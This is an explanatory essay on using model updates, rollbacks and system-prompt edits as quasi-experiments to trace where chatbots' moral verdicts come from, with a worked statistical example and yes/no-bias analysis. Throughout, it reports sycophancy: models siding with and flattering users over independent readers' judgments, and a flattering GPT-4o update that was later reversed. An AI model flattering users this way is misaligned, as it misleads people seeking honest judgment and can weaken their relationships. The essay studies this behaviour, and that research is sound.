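# Model updates and rollbacks as evidence of where an AI's moral verdicts come from

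## Moral verdicts from AI models and the decisions that shape them

A moral verdict is an AI model's answer to whether an act, a person or a policy is right, wrong, acceptable or blameworthy. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok routinely give such verdicts, often on small private matters. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations of whatever a user types. Developers revise these models many times a year, and a revision can change the verdicts. When the developer then explains or withdraws the revision, outsiders get some evidence about what had been producing the verdict.

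Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they skipped a close friend's wedding because the trip was expensive and they were worn out. The friend has stopped replying, and the user asks whether they were wrong. One version of the chatbot might reply that the user looked after themselves and that a real friend would understand. The next version, under the same name in the same app, might reply that staying away hurt the friend and that the user owes an apology, or it might give no verdict and ask what the two of them had said to each other before the wedding.

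The wedding is an invented case, but all three replies have real counterparts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who is to blame. Readers had blamed the person who wrote each post, but the models cleared that person in 51% of cases on average. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or side with its user. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a change in the other direction, with Opus 4.7 showing half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. OpenAI made the reply without a verdict a policy. Its *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that ChatGPT should not answer a question like "Should I break up with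 my boyfriend?" and should help the user think it through.

One answer from one version is weak evidence of what "the model's verdict" is. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Reddit forum's five options (author at fault, other party at fault, both, neither, not enough information), and a model's choice among them may depend on its role. According to *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), seven models shifted towards agreement or evasion when they answered a post's author directly instead of judging the post as independent evaluators. A test in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a model both parties' accounts of the same conflict and counts how often it clears both narrators, in which case its verdict depends on who is asking.

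An attribution is a claim that a given cause, such as a score used in training or a written instruction, explains why the model gives a verdict. Anthropic identified the situations in which Claude gave in to users, built artificial relationship scenarios around them, and trained the new model on those scenarios. It then measured less sycophancy. Anthropic declined to attribute the drop to the scenarios, the obvious candidate, because many other things had changed between the two models and it had no version that differed only in the scenarios.

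### How a verdict takes shape

A developer can influence the answer to the wedding question at several points, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the main ones in order. The company starts from a base model, which has learned only from general text. It trains that model on example answers written by people or by existing models. Then it has the model write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. The last two steps are called post-training.

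Models learn a good deal about morality from general text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines seven base models and finds that each model's internal states separate the language of five moral concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty, from other language. All 35 combinations of model and concern scored above the threshold of 0.55, although that threshold was low, since chance is 0.5. Post-training selectively strengthened or weakened this structure but did not create it. A model therefore picks up something about promises and friends even without training on a company's guidelines.

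Training on example answers can quickly change a model's stance. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained the same small Llama model on two public collections of examples and tracked its stance on immigration. With WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and an older OpenAI model, the share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points within the first 9% of the training steps. With Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, the share of neutral answers hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points. The researchers think WildChat probably had this effect because the older OpenAI model tended to answer such questions neutrally. If so, the Llama model's neutrality came from OpenAI's past choices about its own model.

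The scores come next. A reward signal is a score that makes some responses more likely and others less likely, and OpenAI combines several, for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its guidelines and whether users like the answer. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for what this training aims at. Let p₀(y) be the probability of answer y beforehand, r(y) its score, and β a constant that sets how hard the scores push. The probability afterwards is

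p₁(y) = p₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

where Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. For two rival verdicts Z cancels, and the new odds are the old odds multiplied by exp(β × the gap in score). Say the model was three times as likely to blame the wedding guest as to clear them, and the scores favour clearing. If β times the gap is 1, the multiplier is about 2.7 and the model still leans very slightly towards blame. If it is 2, the multiplier is about 7.4 and the model now clears the guest by roughly five to two. Real training only approximates the formula, but the lesson carries over: a change in the scores alone can flip a verdict, and whether it does depends on what the earlier stages left behind.

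The method and order of training matter as well as the data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on survey answers from pairs of social groups, mixed in eleven proportions from none to all of one group's majority opinions. When the models answered without reasoning first, they generally favored one group's opinions more strongly than the data did on questions the training covered. The size of this excess depended more on the sequence of training methods than on the model or the groups. A second round of training on example answers, balanced between the groups, removed an existing leaning, but balanced training on pairs of better and worse answers barely changed it. Even training with no moral aim can shift moral answers. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) compares two versions of a model first trained on texts about compassion,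 one later trained for general helpfulness and the other for programming. The programming version scored 32 percentage points higher on English questions about the treatment of animals.

Written guidelines mostly take effect through these same stages. Anthropic calls its document a constitution; in the relationship training, the model produced two answers to each scenario and a separate copy of Claude graded them against it. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as partly a target and concedes that training may lag behind it or teach something that conflicts with it. Under the latest revision, of 29 October 2026, the model should not infer that a user wants a particular viewpoint merely from what the user seems to want to hear, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains. This applies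 directly to the wedding guest seeking reassurance. But CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text. The date of a rule change is therefore a poor guide to when verdicts changed.

A developer can make changes more quickly through the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message, because rewriting it requires no retraining. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list one such edit in January 2026, meant to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Other layers operate outside the model, including filters that block or replace text, stored memories of the user, and routing. OpenAI's notes from October 2025 describe a router that sends conversations with signs of acute distress to a chosen model. A user who is curious about their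 conduct and a user in despair over it could therefore get their verdicts from different models.

### Causes that overlap

People who argue about a disputed verdict tend to blame one of four things: the text the model learned from, the people who rated its answers, the company's guidelines, or the company's commercial incentives. The four are too entangled to treat as competing explanations.

What looks like the human raters' judgment can come partly from the text used to train a base model. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use it to score answers in place of the raters. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same human preferences but built on different base models. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma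 gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom". The researchers traced the difference back to the base models.

The distinction between raters and guidelines blurs when a model grades answers using the guidelines, as at Anthropic. Public opinion also influences the guidelines. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, and the company changed its Model Spec at some of the points where they disagreed with it. So do business interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, but also commits OpenAI to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. A cautious answer about a friend's wedding could therefore reflect concern for the user, the company, or both.

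Thumbs-up data best shows how users' opinions and commercial goals are entangled. In one 2025 update, OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal. Each click records a user's opinion of an answer, but it also serves a product goal, since OpenAI says that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly and hopes that they will subscribe. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again, but they became less willing to repair the conflict they had asked about. If the wedding guest clicks thumbs-up on "a real friend would understand", it is hard to separate how much users and profit each shaped the next version's verdict.

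Claims that a mechanism shaped a model's verdicts are easier to test than claims that a motive did. A developer can remove the thumbs-up signal, retrain the model and compare the verdicts, but nobody can remove the wish for subscribers while keeping everything else the same.

### Versions, names and interfaces

Any such comparison requires knowing which model gave which answer, and product names don't reliably identify the model. A snapshot is a fixed, dated copy of a model that researchers can test again later. An alias is a name that the developer can redirect to a newer version. *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a company table in which the alias gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to a snapshot from June 2023 and would switch to another on 11 December. A program that asked the wedding question on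 the 10th and again on the 12th would have reached two models under one name. Using snapshots solves this only for a while, because OpenAI regularly retires old models, according to its *Deprecations* page.

An update deploys a changed model or changed instructions, and a rollback restores an earlier version. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. Developers cannot always describe what an update changed. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it told users that people tended to prefer the new version but that it could not yet say exactly how the responses differed.

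A model's verdict may also depend on how the question reaches it. Researchers mostly use the programming interface, or API, which lets software send questions automatically and in bulk. Ordinary users type into the chat product, which has its own system prompt, filters and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by running 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, about conspiracies, manic ideas and pseudoscience. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and other harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat product. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller and ran the other way. These gaps appeared even though OpenAI offers the API versions used in the study specifically for evaluating the chat models. Each condition had only fourteen conversations, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, and none of the conversations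 was about blame. But the direction of the gap is unpredictable elsewhere too. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), seven models gave less hostile answers to psychological questionnaires through the API than through the chat interface. A researcher who puts the wedding question to the API therefore cannot assume that users of the chat product see the same verdict.

The facts of the wedding stay the same from one version of the model to the next, so the reason the verdict changed matters to the guest deciding whether to apologise. If it flipped because a developer gave more weight to thumbs-up clicks, the guest has learned something about the weighting. But the guest may have learned something about the wedding if new examples taught the model to consider the absent friend's side. Philosophers disagree about whether a verdict's origin can discredit it, in a debate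 over what they call debunking arguments.

Outsiders can seldom vary the causes of a model's moral verdicts, so they rely on changes that developers make for their own reasons. Such a change helps attribute a verdict to one cause only if it separates that cause from the others. Three well-known episodes may meet this condition: Google's 2024 correction of Gemini's images of people, OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025, and xAI's 2025 changes to Grok's written instructions.

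## When a version change counts as a natural experiment

Suppose the chatbot clears the wedding guest on Monday and blames them on Friday, and the developer released an update on Wednesday. The update is the most obvious explanation, but other things may also have changed between Monday and Friday. Social scientists, who often cannot run their own experiments, have spent decades working out when a change someone else made can support a causal conclusion.

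A natural experiment is a change that researchers did not make but that separates cases well enough to support a causal conclusion. Methodologists disagree about how well it must separate them. Dunning (2012), in *Standard natural experiments*, requires a social or political process to have assigned cases to a treatment at random, or as good as at random. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, use the term more loosely, for a contrast between an event such as an earthquake and a comparison condition without it.

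Two cases from Titiunik's *Natural Experiments* (2021) show what the strict standard requires. Texas state senators drew slips of paper from a bowl to learn whether they would first serve two years or four. Chance alone decided who got the short term, so a researcher can compare the two groups directly. In Copenhagen in 1996, city officials picked four of fifteen districts for a trial of local administration because the four were representative of the city. A researcher studying the trial's effect on turnout in a later referendum must first argue that the officials' choice was unrelated to turnout.

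Titiunik's own definition has three conditions. The researcher neither designed nor carried out the assignment, does not know the exact probabilities behind it, and can point to an outside factor that gave every case some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it (0 < pᵢ < 1, where pᵢ is the probability that case i receives the treatment). Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a fair comparison. For that, the researcher must also assume unconfoundedness, meaning that the probabilities do not depend on how the cases would have turned out with or without the treatment.

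A quasi-experiment tests the effect of something that people can change, but without random assignment. Often an administrator decides who gets the treatment and when. A developer scheduling an update has the same role, and developers tend to change a model because of how it behaves, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its o4-mini snapshot. When behaviour triggers the change, the assignment depends on the outcome and unconfoundedness fails. Most version changes are therefore suited to quasi-experiments, in which the researcher has to identify rival explanations and show that each is implausible. They are natural experiments only in the looser sense, and only if the researcher succeeds in ruling out those explanations. The preface to Dunning's *Natural Experiments in the Social Sciences* warns of "conceptual stretching", which means calling studies natural experiments when they lack the hallmarks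 of the method.

A few version changes come closer to the strict standard. If a developer gives a new version to a random tenth of accounts first, anyone who knows which accounts have it can compare the two versions' verdicts directly. A date set in advance can also help. OpenAI scheduled the switch of the gpt-3.5-turbo alias ahead of time, so the timing probably had nothing to do with any sudden shift in how the old model judged weddings. But *When Natural Experiments Are Neither Natural nor Experiments* examines four published cases and finds that in all four, a valid estimate required doubtful assumptions beyond random assignment. The alias switch replaced one entire model with another, so it can show that the new model judges differently, but any difference between the two models could be the reason.

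Researchers have used updates as natural experiments to study users' feelings rather than models' verdicts. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* reports that Julian De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. They found that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for the companion app Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Replika update followed an order from Italy's data protection authority. Its timing therefore did not depend on how users had been feeling.

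### What a causal claim commits one to

All these designs rest on an idea about what causal claims mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008) surveys theories in which causes are "handles or devices for manipulating effects". In the philosopher James Woodward's 2003 version, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention in this sense must fix the value of X by itself, overriding whatever normally determines X. It must also affect Y only through X and be uncorrelated with other causes of Y.

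Let X be the weight that a developer gives to users' thumbs-up clicks in training, and let Y be the share of conflicts in which the model sides with the user. Setting the weight to zero and retraining the model with everything else unchanged is an intervention on X. If the same release also includes a new system prompt, the release can affect Y by a second route, and the change in Y no longer measures the effect of the clicks alone. The same problem arises if the developer drops the clicks in a week when complaints about flattery also lead its staff to adjust the filters, because the change in X is then correlated with another cause of Y.

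Earlier theories of this type gave free human action a central role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that it cannot play that role, and version changes show why. An accident that altered only the weight on thumbs-up clicks would be better evidence about the clicks than a carefully planned release that altered six things, even though the release looks more like an experiment because it is deliberate. Woodward's conditions concern what the change affects, and the intentions behind it matter for the separate question of whom to hold responsible.

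A claim about an intervention can also be true if nobody has intervened. "The model would have blamed the guest without the thumbs-up clicks" is about a model trained without those clicks, which may never have existed. Version changes are useful because they sometimes produce a model close to it.

### Before and after

The simplest design gives the model the same set of moral conflicts before and after the update and attributes any difference in its verdicts to the update. This assumes that nothing else relevant changed in between. Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, call this design pre-experimental and rank it below quasi-experiments.

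With human subjects, the assumption often fails because people change without treatment. *Quasi-Experimental Research* cites a review of depression studies in which participants on waiting lists improved by 10 to 15% on average before receiving any therapy. A researcher who treated them and compared their symptoms before and after would have credited the therapy with that improvement.

A frozen model does not change over time. If the developer keeps snapshots of both versions available, a researcher can test both on the same moral conflicts on the same afternoon, which removes most of the usual worries about the passage of time. Psychologists cannot do this, because they cannot retest a patient as they were before therapy. A simple before-and-after comparison is therefore stronger for AI models than its reputation suggests. In the chat product, however, the old version usually disappears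 when the new one arrives. The researcher then has to rely on answers collected earlier, and the filters, stored memories or routing may have changed since.

The measuring instrument can change as well. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* gives the example of a school that tests its pupils twice with different forms of a mathematics test. If the second form is easier, scores rise even if the teaching had no effect. Researchers who study models often use another language model to sort thousands of answers into "sides with the user" and "does not". If they reach that grader through an alias and its developer updates it between the two tests, the verdicts can appear to shift when only the grading has changed. Researchers can easily avoid this by saving every answer and grading the old and new ones together with one fixed grader.

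If the test items have been published, the newer version may have been trained on them. For example, its training text may include a post from r/AmITheAsshole along with the readers' votes. The newer version may then match the readers' verdict on that post because it has learned the votes, even though its judgment of unfamiliar conflicts has not changed. Testing with unpublished conflicts guards against this.

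### Adding a comparison model

The next design adds a comparison model, one that the update did not affect, and tests it at the same two times. Call the changed model A and the comparison model B, and write 0 for the test before the update and 1 for the test after it. Then

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

Subtracting B's change from A's, which economists call difference in differences, removes the effect of anything that moved both models equally, such as an altered grader. The key assumption is that A would have moved as much as B did without the update. Nobody can observe this once A has been updated, so the assumption always needs an argument. Several earlier tests in which the two models moved together would provide a good one.

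Subtracting the change in a comparison model, B, from the change in the updated model, A, can give a wrong estimate if B changed too. Researchers may have accessed B through an alias that was redirected to a new version, or the developer may have edited a system prompt that both models share. If B received part of the same change as A, the subtraction removes part of the effect and the estimate comes out too small. Rival companies also react to each other. After a public row about one flattering chatbot, a competitor might make its own less flattering. If researchers are using the competitor's model as B, that drop in flattery inflates the estimate for A.

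The subtraction is also valid only if a percentage point means the same thing for both models. A comparison model that already sides with users 95% of the time cannot rise by 18 points, so its stability is weak evidence of what A would have done. A change in the grader may also affect the two models' scores unequally. If the new grader more often counts long, sympathetic answers as agreement, it will raise the score of whichever model writes such answers.

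A good comparison model is an unchanged snapshot that has a similar starting score, writes similarly, and runs through the same interface. An older snapshot from the same developer often fits best, as long as the update did not also affect it through a shared layer.

### Change followed by reversal

A rollback adds a third observation. If a model sides with the user more often after an update and less often again after the rollback, any rival explanation must involve something else that began with the update and ended with its withdrawal. Shadish and colleagues call this quasi-experimental design the removed-treatment design. They also describe a repeated-treatment design, in which the treatment is reintroduced. Developers seldom reintroduce an update that embarrassed them, so outsiders can rarely use this second design.

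The design depends on the rollback restoring the earlier conditions and on the effect disappearing when its cause does. Neither is certain. A developer under pressure may edit the system prompt on Sunday and restore the old model on Tuesday, so a test on Wednesday would reflect both changes. In a product with memory, the restored model may also read notes that the updated model saved about the user, so some of the effect could outlast the update.

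Because developers act on what they observe, regression to the mean can also make a reversal seem to have an effect when it had none. For example, if a model's true rate of siding with users is 70% and its developer tests it every week on 100 new conflicts, the weekly score will vary by several points by chance. If the developer reverses an update only when the score reaches 78%, the next score will probably be nearer 70% even if the reversal changes nothing, and the fall of about 8 points could be mistaken for its effect. Researchers avoid this error by estimating the effect from new tests and leaving out the score that prompted the reversal.

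### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Researchers collect conflicts like the wedding and record how often each model sides with the user. They test model A before an update, after the update and after a rollback. They also test model B, which the update doesn't affect, before and after the update.

| | Before the update | After the update | After the rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
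| Model A (updated, then rolled back) | 60% | 78% | 62% |
| Model B (comparison) | 58% | 61% | no test |

Comparing model A before and after the update gives an effect of 18 points. Model B rose by 3 points without the update, so the net effect is 18 − 3 = 15 points. The rollback result is consistent with this estimate. If the drift that raised B by 3 points had also raised A by 3 points and then stopped, A would have scored 63% without the update, close to the 62% it scored after the rollback.

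How far can anyone trust the 15 points? Each percentage comes from a limited number of conflicts, and another batch would have given slightly different percentages. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. A percentage p from n independent items has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of four independent tests add up, so the standard error of the net effect is

√(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.58 × 0.42 + 0.61 × 0.39) / √n = 0.945 / √n

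With 100 items in each test, the standard error is about 9.5 points. A rough 95% interval, two standard errors either way, then runs from −4 to 34, so the data are compatible with no effect. Quadrupling the number of items to 400 per test only halves the standard error, to about 4.7 points, and the interval then runs from roughly 6 to 24.

The calculation assumes a new batch of conflicts for every test. Using the same batch each time usually does much better, because some conflicts invite sympathy for the user whichever version is answering, and pairing removes that variation. Suppose that, among the same 100 conflicts, model A switches to the user's side in 20 and away from it in 2. The net rise is still 18 points. For a paired comparison only the switches matter. If g is the share of items that switch towards the user and l the share that switch away, the variance of the change is

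(g + l − (g − l)²) / n

which gives a standard error of 4.3 points for model A. Two separate batches of 100 would have given 6.4. If model B switches towards the user in 5 conflicts and away in 2, its standard error is 2.6 points. Provided the two models' switches are unrelated to each other, the standard error of the net effect is about 5.1 points. Pairing has made 100 conflicts almost as informative as 400 were in each unpaired test. The gain depends on how stable the verdicts are, and a model that changed its mind at random on every second conflict would lose most of it.

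The example also has only one updated model and one comparison model, and adding more conflicts would not fix this weakness. Shadish and colleagues describe the same problem with two school classes, one of which gets a new treatment. If the classes differ afterwards, the reason could be the treatment or the teacher, and testing more pupils in the same two classes will not show which. Similarly, the standard error of 4.7 points accounts for chance in which conflicts the researchers picked, but not for anything else that was peculiar to model A that month.

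Testing several comparison models shows how much scores change without an update. Suppose five models that were not updated change by −2, 0, 1, 3 and 4 points. A rise of 18 points in model A, which was updated, is then well outside the range of the others. If the five had changed by −15, −6, 2, 9 and 17 points, the same rise would look unremarkable, no matter how many conflicts it was measured on.

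### Changes that arrive together

Even a precise estimate of 15 points covers the whole update. When an update changes several things at once, researchers can't work out the effect of each change from the overall result. Dunning (2012), in *How relevant is the intervention?*, describes the same limit in political science, where one intervention may combine several treatments and hide the effect of the one being studied.

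Suppose the invented update contained a new reward signal, new example answers and a revised system prompt, and the developer introduced and withdrew all three together. The reward signal could account for the whole 15-point rise, or each component could contribute 5 points. The reward signal could also add 20 points while the new examples subtract 5. Or no component might have any effect alone, but the reward signal and the examples together could produce all 15 points. Each of these possibilities would produce the same rise and the same fall after the rollback. The reversal makes it more credible that the update caused the change, but it doesn't help identify which components were responsible.

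Testing more conflicts or more comparison models does not help either, because the measurement requires another version of the model. To measure the effect of component a when b and c are present, you need a version with b and c but without a. To describe every separate and combined effect of three components, you need all eight combinations, including the version with none of them. Anthropic lacked a version with none of the components for its relationship scenarios. A developer can pay to train the missing versions, but outsiders get them only if the developer happens to release or withdraw the components at different times.

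A change in verdicts may also have no single cause among the components of an update. Shadish and colleagues use the example of a match that starts a forest fire. The match needs dry leaves and oxygen, and lightning could have started a fire without it, but it is still a cause because it contributed something that nothing else in those conditions did. Similarly, a reward signal for pleasing users might shift verdicts towards the user only after another change has weakened whatever held the signal in check. A company that said the new signal caused the shift and a critic who said removing the old safeguard caused it could then both be right.

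Outsiders can sometimes narrow down which component of an update changed a verdict by asking what else each component should have changed. New example answers about relationships should affect verdicts on weddings but probably not praise for bad poems, whereas a signal that rewards pleasing the user should affect both. If the model praises bad poems more and also sympathises more with wedding guests, that suggests the signal was responsible. This evidence is only suggestive, because training on a narrow set of examples can affect distant topics in ways nobody predicted.

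A change to a system prompt is more likely to count as a natural experiment than a change to training. A developer can alter one sentence in a prompt without changing the model, and anyone who has both versions of the prompt can often run them on the same model. If the verdict changes with the new sentence and changes back with the old one, the evidence that the sentence caused the change is about as strong as such evidence gets.

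### Intended changes, side effects, unauthorised edits and corrections

Finding the component that moved a verdict still leaves open whose decision the verdict reflects. That depends on how the change came about.

A change is intended when the developer meant to alter verdicts of this kind. For example, OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should stop telling people whether to leave their partners. If the answers then move in the announced direction, an outsider can attribute them to company policy and ask the company to defend them on moral grounds. The announcement supplies a prediction made in advance, which is better evidence than an explanation offered after the verdicts have moved. The designs above are still needed, because a company may announce a policy that its next model fails to follow or that an earlier model already followed.

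A change in a model's moral verdicts is a side effect when the developer was trying to change something else. A company might train a model to program better or be friendlier, and find afterwards that it excuses its users more readily. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 is the best-known candidate. The verdict then comes from the training procedure, and the company is responsible for choosing that procedure and for failing to notice its effect. But it would be a mistake to read the verdict as the company's moral opinion, since perhaps nobody there held it.

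Some edits are unauthorised, as xAI said of one change to Grok's instructions in 2025. How such an edit changed a verdict is often unusually clear, because the edit may be a few lines of text that the company can remove within hours. The verdict then traces to those lines and the person who wrote them. The company is responsible for its access controls, its review process and how long the edit stayed in place. Outsiders can't easily check whether an edit really lacked permission, and a company has an obvious reason to say it did.

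A correction is a change made in response to behaviour that the developer has decided not to accept, such as Google's 2024 change to Gemini's images of people. That change is good evidence that Google rejected the old output, whether on moral grounds or because of the bad publicity, and it makes Google answerable for the new output. It is weaker evidence about what caused the old output, because a correction can work without removing the original cause. For example, a new line in the system prompt that discourages flattery may make a model less flattering even if the flattery came from a reward signal. A rollback is more informative because it removes the suspected cause and adds nothing to offset it, at least when the developer changes nothing else at the same time.

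One episode can combine several of these. A company may intend a friendlier tone, get more indulgent verdicts as a side effect, and then correct them. An outsider cannot tell from the verdicts alone which account is true. The invented scores of 60, 78 and 62% would look the same if the developer had wanted more agreement and then changed its mind, if it had never wanted more agreement, or if an employee had rewritten the system prompt without permission. To distinguish these possibilities, an outsider would need records of who decided what and when, which the developer usually holds.

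## Telling a changed verdict from noise, wording and refusal

Every design for studying an update starts with a score, such as the share of conflicts in which a model sides with the user. That score can rise from 60% to 78% even if the model still leans the same way on every conflict. The new version may say "yes" more readily, refuse less often or reason for longer, or the rise may be chance. Researchers have to rule out these explanations before they attribute a moral change to anyone.

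### Wording and format

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the wedding guest was wrong to stay away and then, in a separate conversation, whether staying away was acceptable. A model with a settled verdict should say "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, but language models often give the same answer to both. Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that a one-word answer combines a verdict, a word, and that word's place in the list of options. If reversing the question changes the apparent verdict, any of the three could be the reason.

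Huang separates them by varying each one independently. The experiment uses twenty established moral dilemmas, each of which sets a course that does harm or breaks a rule for the greater good against a course that keeps to the rule. In the basic comparison, two prompts are identical except that one asks "Do you APPROVE" of the harmful course and the other "Do you OPPOSE" it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the harmful course when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. Then

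z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

A pull towards the word "yes" raises p₊ and lowers p₋, so it cancels out of z, which measures the model's stance. The pull itself is measured by b, where the stance cancels out. Huang also lists the options in both orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". The average of b over the two orders is the pull towards a word, and half the difference between the two values is the pull towards a position.

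If a model tends to answer "yes", the cause could still be either the word itself or the affirmative verdict it expresses. Huang therefore replaces the words with the letters A and B, and lets A stand for yes in some prompts and for no in others. If the model still tends to choose the affirmative, the word cannot be the cause. Huang calls this tendency "verdict attachment".

The experiment ran 1.35 million trials on ten models in 23 configurations, and every configuration showed at least one pull distinguishable from zero. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning off had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last, but no detectable verdict attachment. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no pull towards either word, but its verdict attachment was 0.42. A researcher who only reversed the question would have detected no problem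 with Luna. The 0.42 figure depends on how the question is reversed, however. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb, the estimates fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and were no longer distinguishable from zero.

Someone who neither approves nor opposes could honestly say "no" to both questions, so a double "no" need not be a fault. Huang replies that the tendency to answer "no" fell sharply when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", and that models asked for a decision in their own words committed to one 97.5% of the time.

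A change in these pulls between versions could easily look like a moral change. A model with no leaning on some dilemma (z = 0) and a pull of 0.70 towards "no" endorses the harmful course 15% of the time when asked whether it approves, and 85% of the time when asked whether it opposes. If the next version has the same stance but no pull, both figures become 50%. A researcher who asks only about approval will report that support for the harmful course more than tripled, while one who asks only about opposition will report that it fell sharply. Real versions differ in this way: Sonnet 4.5 had a pull towards "no", and Sonnet 5 had the strongest pull towards "yes" of all the models. Neither release date nor size predicted a model's pulls, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction.

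Pulls matter most in close cases. Huang fits the formula

p± = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))

where θ is the model's stance, measured separately with rating scales, m is the pull in the same units, and s is a measure of indecision. When s is small, the model switches abruptly from never endorsing a course to always endorsing it as θ passes zero. With m = −0.4 and s = 0.2, a model with no leaning (θ = 0) endorses the course 12% or 88% of the time, depending on which way round the question is. If the model favours the course as strongly as the scale allows (θ = 1), the figures are 95% and over 99%. A test made up of clear-cut conflicts can therefore hide a large pull. It is also a poor place to look for moral change, since a model that already blames someone in every trial has to move a long way before its score moves at all.

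A change in s alone can also be mistaken for a changed verdict. Suppose an update leaves the stance at a slight θ = 0.1, with no pull, but lowers s from 0.4 to 0.05. Endorsement then rises from 56% to 88%. Users would certainly notice, but the model would only be following the same slight leaning more consistently. The fitted values of s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across Huang's configurations, so a difference of this size between two versions is realistic.

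Researchers can avoid most of this by asking for a rating or a free-text decision instead of a yes or no. Huang had models rate how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 equivalent forms of the question. Ratings typically differed between forms by 0.10 to 0.21, while the yes-or-no effects reached 0.9 on the same scale. In another test, models stated a decision in their own words and a separate model classified it. Classifiers from two developers agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never assigned opposite verdicts. The free-text verdicts also correlated with the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. These results come from twenty well-known dilemmas, which may have been in the models' training data.

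Format also matters for everyday conflicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested four models on posts from r/AmITheAsshole. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts. Retelling the conflict from another point of view, such as in the third person, changed 24.3%. Giving the models only the post, without instructions, changed 55%. Without instructions, verdicts blaming the post's author also fell from 38% to 9%, and about a fifth of answers contained no verdict. The size of this last effect is uncertain, because another model had to sort the free-form answers and human annotators agreed with each other on only two-thirds of a sample. But a researcher who demanded a verdict before an update and collected ordinary chat replies after it would probably find far fewer verdicts blaming the author, even if the update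 had changed nothing.

### Refusals and other non-answers

A model that declines to answer has not given a moral verdict, but a carelessly built score can count the refusal as one. The best-documented case began with *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025), which compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with its o1-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. The paper used two dilemmas in which one death saves five people. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a bridge into its path. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, tend to accept both sacrifices, while many other people accept only pulling the lever.

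Pfeffer and colleagues asked each model each question 1,000 times. GPT-4o answered "yes" to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini did so 99.2% of the time. For the footbridge question, the figures were 0% and 40.1%. They called this "clear evidence for a systematic shift in ethical stances" and asked whether better reasoning makes models more utilitarian. They acknowledged that they had not varied the wording to check whether the answers were consistent. In their trolley prompt, they named the problem without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?", and required a yes or no plus the number of deaths.

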